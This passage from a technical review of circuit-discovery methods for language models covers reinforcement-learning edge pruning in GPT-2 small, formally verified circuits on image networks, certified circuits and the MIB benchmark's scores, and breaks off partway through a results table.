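ACDC, Best-of-N and learned masks all start from nothing for each new behaviour. Running ACDC for hours on IOI does not speed up its search on Greater-Than. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to train a search that carries over to new behaviours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network called a policy chooses actions and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Here the actions remove edges from GPT-2 small, and the reward depends on the size and faithfulness of the remaining circuit. Khadka trained a single policy on twelve behaviours and ran it on seven others.

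### A score based on the whole distribution

Khadka compares the circuit's predictions for the next token with the full model's:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, and KL_cut is its value when every edge is ablated. A circuit whose predictions match the model's exactly has an f of 1, an empty circuit has an f of 0, and a circuit that does worse than the empty one has a negative f. Since a KL divergence is never negative, f cannot exceed 1. A circuit that outperforms the model has a normalized faithfulness above 1, but its f is below 1 because its predictions differ from the model's.

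An f of 0.9 can be a loose requirement on logit difference. If the two names in an IOI sentence were the only possible next tokens, GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.80 would give the right name a probability of 0.978, and the corrupted input's 0.03 would give it 0.507. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.57, so a circuit with an f of 0.9 would have a divergence of 0.057 from the full model. It could reach that by giving the right name a probability of 0.89, which corresponds to a logit difference of 2.09 and a normalized faithfulness of only 0.55.

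### What the policy receives and what it can do

The policy starts from a set of candidate edges and removes some at each step. Before each step it receives a description of the current circuit:

- 16 numbers for each candidate edge, including its signed EAP-IG score, its rank, the layers it connects, and whether it feeds a query, key or value.
- 7 numbers for each component, including its layer, its type, and the number and total score of the candidate edges that leave it.
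- The mask, which records which edges remain.
- 6 numbers on progress, including the current f, its last change and the share of the step limit already used.

These numbers don't identify which head in a layer an edge belongs to, so the policy can't memorise which heads are name movers and has to rely on patterns in scores, layers and types.

The policy can then stop and return the circuit, remove a batch of 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove every remaining edge out of one component. Removals are permanent, as in ACDC. Each action takes one forward pass to evaluate, however many edges it removes, whereas ACDC needs a pass for every edge it tests.

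The policy picks the edges of a batch one after another and recalculates its preferences after each pick. Khadka does this to avoid removing two edges that can each be removed alone but not together, such as both inputs of an OR node. But GPT-2 small does not run between picks, so the policy has to predict from the edges' features which ones can replace each other.

### The reward

Khadka defines a value for every circuit and rewards each action by the change in that value:

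Φ = w·(1 − k/K) − λ·max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, K is the number of candidates (3,000), and τ is the faithfulness target. The first term rises as the circuit shrinks, and the second is a penalty that applies only when f is below the target. The weights are w = 1 and λ = 5. Apart from a mild discount on later steps, the rewards in one run add up to the final Φ minus the starting Φ.

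With these weights, removing 30 edges adds 0.01 to the reward, and a drop in f to 0.002 below the target cancels that gain. Khadka describes the target as a near-hard constraint. In the experiments, however, the target was the f of the complete candidate set, so the penalty applies to any drop from the starting level. The reward therefore acts more like a tradeoff between f and the number of edges. Removing edges increases the reward if it lowers f by less than 1/15,000 per edge, which resembles ACDC's threshold.

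### The prefilter

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, too many for the policy to choose among, so Khadka first scores them with EAP-IG, keeps the 3,000 with the highest absolute scores, and permanently ablates the rest. Attribution therefore does much of the search, leaving the policy only 9% of the edges to consider.

Khadka calls the f of the circuit with all 3,000 candidate edges the ceiling. It is 1.00 for a pronoun task and 0.93 to 0.99 for the IOI variants, but 0.85 to 0.92 for the docstring variants. On docstring, ACDC searched the whole graph and found a 502-edge circuit with an f of 0.94, so the prefilter had discarded edges that help. Removing a harmful edge can raise f above the ceiling, and on one task the policy finished at 0.94 when the ceiling was 0.92.

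Finding a faithful circuit for induction required about 16,000 candidates. Khadka therefore excluded the task and describes its circuit in GPT-2 small as diffuse. But so many candidates may have been needed because the ranking was poor. On a task described below, a 3,000-edge circuit built from EAP-IG scores fell just short of an f of 0.9, while ACDC reached 0.93 with 108 edges.

### Training and deployment

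The twelve training behaviours are four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. The variants differ in wording or function signature, so the policy trained on three mechanisms rather than twelve. Each behaviour has twenty pairs of original and corrupted prompts. Training took 1,200 rounds of 512 actions, or about 600,000 forward passes.

The trained policy still samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, so each run, or rollout, gives a different circuit. Khadka samples sixteen rollouts and keeps the most faithful circuit. Best-of-N also samples subgraphs, but its variety comes from paraphrases. Keeping the most faithful circuit, rather than the smallest one above a faithfulness target, favours large circuits.

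Khadka counts 17 rollouts of about 150 actions each, or some 2,500 passes per behaviour. Rollouts were limited to 150 actions, so an average this close to the limit means the policy seldom stopped early. A higher limit might have produced smaller circuits.

### Seven behaviours the policy had not seen

Khadka then froze the policy and ran it on seven new behaviours in the same model: gendered pronouns, subject–verb agreement, acronyms, two kinds of syllogism, the capitals of countries, and multiple choice. In the simple syllogism, the model reads "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" and should continue with "true".

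On pronouns, the frozen policy found a circuit with 628 edges and an f of 0.997. On the two syllogism tasks, capitals and multiple choice, its circuits had 753 to 1,175 edges and an f between 0.83 and 0.87. Those circuits are a useful start on a new behaviour, but their f is below the 0.9 that Khadka uses to compare methods.

Eighty more rounds of training on the new behaviour, which Khadka calls a warm start, raised those four scores to between 0.89 and 0.94. The simple syllogism improved most, with its circuit shrinking from 1,175 edges to 290 and its f rising from 0.83 to 0.92. Most of the other circuits shrank only modestly.

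To check that the earlier training was responsible, Khadka trained a new policy from random weights on each of the seven behaviours, for 200 rounds instead of 80. The resulting circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the warm-started ones and at best comparably faithful. Something learned on the first twelve behaviours does carry over, but it could be a fairly simple skill, such as removing low-scoring edges quickly and in large batches.

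### Does the policy improve on its ranking?

If the policy only removed the lowest-scoring edges, it would return the top-ranked edges in the list it was given. Khadka therefore compared each of the policy's circuits with the same number of top-ranked edges, on the seven new behaviours and one variant from each training family. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of the ten. The exception was subject–verb agreement, where the warm start put the top-ranked edges ahead.

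Between 30% and 50% of the edges in each circuit ranked too low to be in a top-ranked circuit of the same size. If the policy had chosen its 1,123 IOI edges at random from the 3,000 candidates, 63% would have ranked too low. The policy therefore follows the ranking but often departs from it. Deleting these low-ranked edges reduced f on nine of the ten behaviours.

These results show that the policy selects edges of its own, but the comparison favours it. The policy's circuit is the best of sixteen, found after measuring f about 2,500 times, while the ranked circuit is a single attempt with no testing. Wu and Barez found that adding random noise to a ranking and keeping the best of ten circuits produced some improvements. A fairer control would give a random pruner the same 2,500 tests. Deleting a third or more of any circuit is also likely to damage it, so the deletion test needs a comparison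 that deletes the same number of high-ranked edges.

Khadka attributes the policy's advantage to EAP-IG's scores correlating only weakly with the edges' true effects, but Hanna and colleagues reported correlations above 0.8 on all six of their tasks. Syed and colleagues found the weak correlation for plain attribution patching, whereas EAP-IG's weakness is in how it ranks the edges.

Khadka also compared the circuits with earlier manual studies. On the six new behaviours with published components, the policy's circuits included 42 of the 44 heads and MLPs named in those studies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit with 500 edges has 1,000 edge ends spread over at most 158 nodes, so it can easily include most of the important components along with many others.

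### Comparison at a fixed faithfulness

Khadka ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same graph and took the smallest circuit each method found with f of at least 0.9. This meant trying three thresholds for ACDC. For EAP-IG, the table gives the smaller of two circuits, one based on the task's own measure and the other on KL divergence. The value of f is in brackets.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges | Policy passes |
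|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) | 2,422 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 6,590 | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) | 2,539 |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 3,401 | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) | 2,427 |
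| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | none up to 3,000 | 290 (0.92) | 2,446 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 9,782 | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) | 2,494 |
| Country's capital | none; best 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.92) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 9,599 | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) | 2,551 |

The table has no passes column for EAP-IG because computing its scores takes only a handful of passes and choosing edges from them takes none. The passes listed for the policy cover only the sixteen-rollout deployment. Its last seven circuits come from warm-started policies, and each warm start took about 41,000 additional passes, more than twice as many as ACDC needed for any behaviour.

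ACDC found a smaller circuit than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours. The policy found smaller circuits than EAP-IG mainly where attribution ranks edges badly, as on the syllogisms, but it did worse on IOI, Greater-Than, pronouns and acronyms. On docstring and capitals, the policy's circuits fell just short of 0.9.

The circuits being compared differ in faithfulness as well as size, because the policy's circuits often exceeded the 0.9 threshold by more than ACDC's did. On IOI, the policy scored 0.96 and ACDC 0.90. If the target was at least 0.96, that difference adds 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 to the reward, which offsets 900 edges. The policy's circuit has 912 more edges, so the two circuits would be about equally good by the training reward. On the simple syllogism, ACDC's circuit was smaller and more faithful.

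ACDC's best circuit scored only 0.72 on capitals, probably because the thresholds Khadka tried (0.001, 0.003 and 0.01) were too high. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, so a low enough threshold must reach 0.9, though perhaps only with a much larger circuit. This contradicts Khadka's conclusion that ACDC cannot capture this behaviour.

### When training would pay off

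Khadka concludes that the policy is neither the smallest option nor the one that uses the least compute, and does not claim that it saves compute overall. The contribution is showing that a search procedure can be learned once and reused.

On the seven new behaviours in the table, ACDC took 6,600 passes on average, and the frozen policy without a warm start took 2,500. At a saving of about 4,100 passes per behaviour, the policy would make up for its 600,000 training passes after roughly 150 new behaviours, though its circuits would still be larger than ACDC's and often less faithful. With a warm start for each behaviour, the policy would never make up for its training passes.

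Scaling up is also difficult because larger models have many more edges. Khadka tested only GPT-2 small. One proposal is to train a second network to predict how an edit changes f. The policy could then plan without running the language model at every step, and might search all 32,491 edges without a prefilter.

### Other searches that learn

A network can also be trained on known circuits instead of being rewarded for faithfulness. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a network that learns from small transformers whose circuits are known by construction, then scores the edges of models it has not seen. On 16 unseen cases, its median probability of ranking a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit was 0.946, nearly matching the 0.950 of a method fitted separately to each case. However, the network needs known circuits to train on, and nobody has a provably correct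 one for GPT-2 small.

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, point out a drawback of rewarding each circuit separately, as Khadka does. If several circuits work, a policy gets the most reward by always proposing the highest-scoring one. Training therefore pushes the policy towards sampling the same circuit every time, so drawing sixteen samples helps less and less as training continues. Tsui and colleagues tested this on logic formulas with about 18 minimal solutions each, and a policy trained with a size penalty found 1.3 of them on average.

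They instead reward a group of samples together. A working circuit earns credit only if no other working circuit in the group is identical to it or contained in it, which discourages duplicates and superfluous parts. This policy found 12.1 of the 18 solutions.

They then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, choosing among its 476 attention heads and MLPs rather than edges. It found about nine circuits for each of ten MMLU subjects, while an ACDC-style search found one. Each circuit had to score above 0.8, by the same formula as Khadka's f, on the prompts used to find it. On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits averaged only 0.38, and those from the ACDC-style search 0.42. The scores in the table could also be too high, since there are only twenty prompt pairs per behaviour, although Khadka's templates vary less than exam questions do.

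## Circuits proved faithful over a range of inputs

Apart from the exhaustive tests on tiny logic networks, every search so far has judged circuits on a finite list of inputs. Such a list can't include every slight change in brightness to even one image, because there are infinitely many. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, ICLR 2026) closes part of this gap with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a neural network's output for every input in a continuous range. The search removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the network.

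### Three guarantees

Input robustness concerns small changes to the input. Take an image x and a radius ε, and consider every image z in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. The circuit C is input-robust if, for all of these images,

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

Here f_G(z) is the full network's logit for the correct class, f_C(z) is the circuit's logit, and δ is a tolerance. Components outside the circuit are set to a constant, which was zero in the experiments.

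Patching robustness requires the circuit's logit on the original image x to stay within δ of f_G(x) when the components outside the circuit take the values they would have if the full network were processing another image z. This must hold for every z in the range, which avoids relying on one arbitrary replacement, such as zero or the mean.

Hadad and colleagues add local minimality to the notions of minimality that Adolfi and colleagues defined. A circuit is locally minimal if it passes the test and removing any single component makes it fail. This is stronger than quasi-minimality, which requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal makes it fail.

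### What the verifier computes

A verifier takes one network, a range for its inputs and a condition on its outputs. Comparing a circuit with its model involves two networks, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, the full network and a copy of the circuit receive the same image, and the condition limits the difference between their logits. For patching robustness, the two halves receive different images, and extra connections carry the values of the non-circuit components from the full network into the circuit. Proving both properties at once requires three copies.

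They used α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining linear bounds with branch and bound, a search that splits a hard problem into easier cases.

A toy network that Hadad and colleagues use for another purpose shows how this works. It has one input x and three hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x) and c = x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is a − b + c, which always equals x. Suppose the proposed circuit is c alone, x ranges from −1 to 1, and δ is 0.1. The gap between network and circuit is a − b, which is always 0, but the verifier has to prove that it stays within 0.1:

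1. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the lines into a bound on the output: a − b ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.
3. It adjusts α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. The best value is α = 1/2, which gives a − b ≤ 1/2. This is too loose, because the lines allow a and b to differ.
4. It splits the range by the sign of x. If x is positive, a and b both equal x. Otherwise both are 0. The gap is 0 in both cases, so the proof is complete.

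The β in the name refers to the use of each split's condition, such as "x is positive", in computing the bounds. Every neuron whose input can have either sign may need a split, so n such neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. Hadad and colleagues gave each query 45 seconds for this stage. If a query runs out of time without a proof, the search has to keep the component.

### One pass or several

The basic search is a single backward pass like ACDC's, but it tests each removal with a proof. A network with 34 neurons takes 34 queries. Hadad and colleagues prove that this pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit, because it eventually reaches a component that it can't remove.

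The search may keep a component that later removals make unnecessary. Suppose two neurons add 1.5 and −0.8 to the logit, and the largest allowed change in the logit, δ, is 1. Removing the 1.5 neuron first would change the logit by 1.5, so the search keeps it. Removing the −0.8 neuron changes the logit by 0.8, so the search deletes it. Removing the 1.5 neuron as well would now leave the logit only 0.7 from its original value, but the search doesn't check that neuron again.

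The exhaustive version keeps going through the remaining components until a whole pass removes nothing, so its result is locally minimal. In the worst case, each pass removes one component, so 34 neurons take 34 + 33 + … + 1 = 595 queries.

Even so, a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than necessary. In the toy network, removing a or b leaves the output wrong by up to 1, and removing c leaves an output of 0. The whole network is therefore locally minimal, although c alone computes the same output. Adding 49 more canceling pairs of neurons would give a locally minimal circuit of 101 neurons when one is enough.

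Adding a neuron can break a working circuit. In this example, c works alone but a and c together do not. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. With a monotonic test, a single pass guarantees that no group of components can be removed from the result without breaking it. Suppose the pass kept a component v, but a smaller circuit within the result works without v. That smaller circuit was still present when the search tried removing v, so by monotonicity the removal would have passed the test and the search would have deleted v.

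Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both input and patching robustness and meets two further conditions. First, the replacement values must come from a range at least as wide as the input range. Second, if components can take certain values on separate inputs, some single input must produce all of those values together. The second condition is hard to meet because neurons that receive the same input vary together. In the toy network, a always equals b, so a = 1, b = 0 never occurs. Hadad and colleagues do not show that their image networks meet this condition, so the minimality guarantee may not apply to them.

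Monotonicity also gives a way to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is therefore a lower bound on circuit size, and if that collection passes the test, it is a minimum circuit. On a network with 34 neurons, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which can take as many as 6,579 queries per image. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the lower bound, so they were minimum circuits, and the rest were larger than the bound.

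### Results on image networks

The experiments covered four small networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a runway image (TaxiNet). In the MNIST network, the components were neurons. In the other three, they were convolutional filters, which scan the image for a pattern.

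Each search used three images, which all came from one class in the classification tasks. Hadad and colleagues ran the single-pass search twice, once checking the gap only on the three images and once proving it over the ranges around them. They then ran the verifier on both resulting circuits. The tolerance δ was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 5 for GTSRB and 0.92 for TaxiNet.

| Network | Components | ε | Size, checked on three images | Share of these that hold over the range | Size, verified | Time, verified |
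|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. All the verified circuits hold over the range because the search accepts only circuits that do. Requiring the proof adds only one to three components to a circuit on average. Most of the circuits checked only on the images themselves failed somewhere in the range, even though the changes to the images are almost invisible.

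A circuit fails here when its logit gap exceeds δ, which need not change the answer. The ordinary search deletes components until the gap is close to δ on the three images, so a slight change to an image can push it over. On MNIST, 73% of the ordinary circuits held under a different criterion, which required only that the correct class keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. The ordinary search is also a weak baseline because it never tests a perturbed image. Including some perturbed copies or using a slightly stricter tolerance would take little extra time and might remove much of the baseline's disadvantage, but Hadad and colleagues did not try either.

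The verified circuits also grow quickly with the range. On MNIST, they averaged 14.5 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 28.8, most of the network, at ε = 0.05. None of the ordinary circuits stayed faithful over the whole range at ε = 0.05.

### When the replacements are too similar

In the patching experiments, Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. On MNIST, 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 56% of the mean-ablation circuits remained faithful when the replacement values varied over a range with ε = 0.01. The verified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation.

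The smaller size may be due more to the test than to the search. The replacement values come from slightly altered versions of the same image, so the ablated neurons still carry nearly all their usual information about it. If ε were 0, every replacement would equal the original value and an empty circuit would pass. Similarly, the search removed every component in one run that tested both kinds of robustness. A corrupted prompt in the IOI task, by contrast, removes the information that decides the answer.

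Hadad and colleagues used wider ranges for patching than for inputs, partly for this reason. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03 and a strict δ of 0.1, the verified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of its checks of the ordinary circuits, and the comparison excludes those checks.

### How far verification scales

The number of neurons that can change sign within the range matters more than the parameter count. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small, but some of its queries change only a single pixel. On two networks with about 20 layers each, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 queries within the limit of 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues also describe networks specially trained to make such proofs possible. Even on those networks, 5% of 60,000 queries were unresolved after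 1,000 seconds, and for one network the share was 14%.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together, which straight lines approximate poorly. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers with three heads each, so at most nine heads, whereas GPT-2 small has 144. They also use a simpler normalisation than usual.

A single pass over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at 45 seconds per query would take 17 days. Worse, most queries would probably time out, so the search would keep nearly every edge and return a circuit almost as large as the model.

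### Do small ranges matter for text?

A slightly brighter photograph is still a photograph, but GPT-2 small receives one of 50,257 token vectors at each position, and a small range around one of them typically contains no other token. A proof over a small range around "Amy" would cover vectors that no text produces, but it would not cover the same sentence with "Amy" changed to "Susan". A range wide enough to include both names would also include a vast number of meaningless vectors, and a good circuit might fail on some of them.

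The competition includes one attempt to deal with this for language. Its creators rewrote sentences in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The verifier must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the same answer for every point in the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

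Small ranges are more relevant inside a language model, where activations vary continuously. A proof over replacement values could in principle cover every value that a head takes across a family of prompts. But that range would be wide, and wide ranges make verification slow and circuits large. The image results have a similar limit, since a proof about the neighbourhoods of three handwritten sevens does not cover a fourth seven in different handwriting.

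People can prove more about a small transformer by using what they know about its mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to models from 151 random seeds.

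Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, settled for a weaker guarantee that does work on GPT-2 small. They certify that the choice of edges would survive small changes to the prompt dataset. Their method draws 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, runs EAP-IG on each, and keeps the edges that appear in a large enough share of the resulting circuits. If each subset drops a prompt with probability p, and an edge must appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, the decision survives r changes to the dataset, where

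r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so adding, removing or swapping any one prompt leaves the decision unchanged, with 99.9% confidence. Because the runs share most of their computation, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as running EAP-IG once.

On Greater-Than, the certified circuit needed 1% of the edges to answer every prompt correctly, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 4%. On IOI, they needed 13% and 30%, respectively. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, which favours their method. The certificate covers only which edges the method selects, so a circuit can be stable but unfaithful. Like other rules based on agreement, the method can also discard both of two interchangeable routes.

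## The MIB benchmark: the methods on shared tasks

Wu and Barez, Li and Janson, and Khadka all compared their methods with EAP or EAP-IG, but each used different prompts, measures and circuit sizes. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which supplies a common set of models, prompts and scoring code for testing methods. Researchers upload circuits, and a public leaderboard ranks them by their scores on prompts the researchers have not seen.

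### Models, tasks and counterfactual prompts

MIB has four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and ARC. The arithmetic task is adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Each MCQA prompt contains the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?" followed by four colours. ARC is a set of school science questions in an easy and a harder version. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly, which leaves 12 pairs when addition and subtraction count separately.

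The table gives the size of each model's graph, by the same count that gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small.

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Edges in a 0.1% circuit | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 157 | 32,491 | 32 | IOI |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 361 | 179,749 | 179 | IOI, MCQA |
| Gemma-2-2B | 235 | 74,218 | 74 | IOI, MCQA, ARC Easy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,057 | 1,592,881 | 1,592 | all |

Gemma has fewer than half as many edges as Qwen, although it is the larger model, because it has only eight heads per layer.

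Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the values for ablated edges. The benchmark measures behaviour as the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. Ablating every edge therefore pushes the model towards the counterfactual answer, as in the pronoun task of Hanna and colleagues. If the full model prefers the original answer as strongly as the fully ablated model prefers the counterfactual one, a circuit with no preference has a normalized faithfulness of 0.5.

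The amount of data varies widely by task. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 private test prompts, which use names that appear nowhere in the public data. MCQA has 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, so its scores are much noisier.

### Two summary measures

MIB scores a method on a series of circuits that contain 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The full model completes the series. For node circuits, keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. Plotting normalized faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve, which MIB summarises in two ways:

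- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the model.

A simplified example has two methods and five circuit sizes. Method A finds a good small circuit and matches the model at larger sizes. Method B starts badly but exceeds the model at larger sizes.

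| Circuit size | Faithfulness, A | Faithfulness, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area between two sizes is the gap between them times the average of the scores at those sizes. For A, CPR is 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.981. For B, it is 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.236. CMD uses the distance from 1 in place of the score, which gives 0.009 for A and 0.394 for B. B therefore does better on CPR, and A does much better on CMD.

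Both measures use a linear scale for circuit size, so the step from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half the range, while circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read, make up about one fiftieth. For example, the faithfulness of a random ranking stays near 0 until the circuit has half the edges and then rises to 1, so its CPR is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its CMD about 0.75.

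CMD is always at least CPR minus 1. For example, if a curve's average height (CPR) is 3, its average distance from 1 (CMD) is at least 2.

### How the baseline methods compare

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of MIB's baseline methods. The table gives a selection of these scores, all with counterfactual values as replacements. "Node IG" applies the integrated-gradients idea of EAP-IG to whole nodes. A dash means nobody ran the method on that pair. The arithmetic row averages the scores for addition and subtraction.

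| Task and model | CPR, exact patching | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, node IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma | – | 1.29 | 3.20 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama | – | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | – | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
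| MCQA, Qwen | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| MCQA, Gemma | – | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| MCQA, Llama | – | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | – | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | – | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP on every model-task pair. Their CMD scores are close, except on IOI in Qwen, where EAP fails. EAP has the better CMD on three of the Llama and Qwen question tasks. Exact single-edge patching does best on IOI in GPT-2 but worse than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks, as it did on hypernymy in the tests by Hanna and colleagues.

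EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2. One set of circuits could not have both scores, but MIB builds a separate set for each metric. For CPR, it ranks edges by signed score, which leaves out the edges that work against the right answer. For CMD, it ranks them by absolute score.

Edge circuits beat node circuits on eight of the 11 rows. On the two Llama ARC tasks, node circuits score the same as a random ranking. One reason node circuits score lower is that adding a node brings in all its outgoing edges, useful or not. Another is that the node baseline was weak. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, raised the number of integration steps from five to ten, the average CPR on the validation prompts rose from 0.82 to 1.30 for node circuits, but only from 1.56 to 1.61 for edge circuits.

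### A model with a planted circuit

MIB also includes InterpBench, a model trained to do its task through a known circuit. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it. The random baseline scored 0.44, EAP 0.73, and EAP-IG 0.71. EAP-IG leads on CPR, but here it did no better than EAP, the method it replaced, which takes less compute. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of embeddings scored highest, at 0.81.

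EAP did slightly better on this model with mean replacement (0.78) or optimal constants (0.77) than with counterfactual values. On IOI in GPT-2, the CMD of those two variants was about 0.30, ten times that of counterfactual EAP. But MIB scores every circuit by ablating with counterfactual values, whatever values the search used, so the mismatch probably explains part of that gap. One planted circuit is weak evidence either way, though it is the only test in the benchmark where the correct circuit is known.

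### Choosing edges more carefully

A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines. Three teams entered eight circuit methods in total. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they turned them into a circuit.

Their first change was the resampling filter. They drew ten datasets from the training prompts with replacement and scored every edge on each. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the edges with a non-negligible average had a positive score on some of the ten datasets and a negative score on others. For each edge, they computed

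mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation / √10)

and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay on one side of a threshold. Suppose an edge has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is zero. The interval runs from 0.001 to 0.039, so the edge stays. With five resamples and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from −0.006 to 0.046, and the edge would go. On the validation prompts, 15 resamples gave a higher CPR than ten on only one of six pairs.

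Their second change was a ratio rule for CMD, where ranking by absolute score can include too many harmful edges. For a budget of 1,000 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the rule first takes the 600 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 400 remaining edges with the highest absolute scores. The best ratio differed between tasks, so they chose it separately for each pair on validation prompts.

The third change replaced the greedy construction, which grows the circuit backwards from the output, with an integer linear program. Let x be 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and let a be the edge's score. A solver then looks for the values of x that maximise

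Σ a·x, with Σ x ≤ k

where k is the budget and every node in use must have at least one kept edge coming in and one going out. In the earlier five-edge example, with a budget of three, the greedy method ended with the path from the embedding through C to the output, whose scores add up to 0.9. The integer program would choose the path from the embedding through B and A, worth 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8. It accepts the weak edge from B to A because that edge joins two strong ones, which a method that adds one edge at a time cannot foresee.

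The gains, averaged over six pairs of model and task on the validation prompts, were small:

| Selection | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 2.60 | 0.071 |
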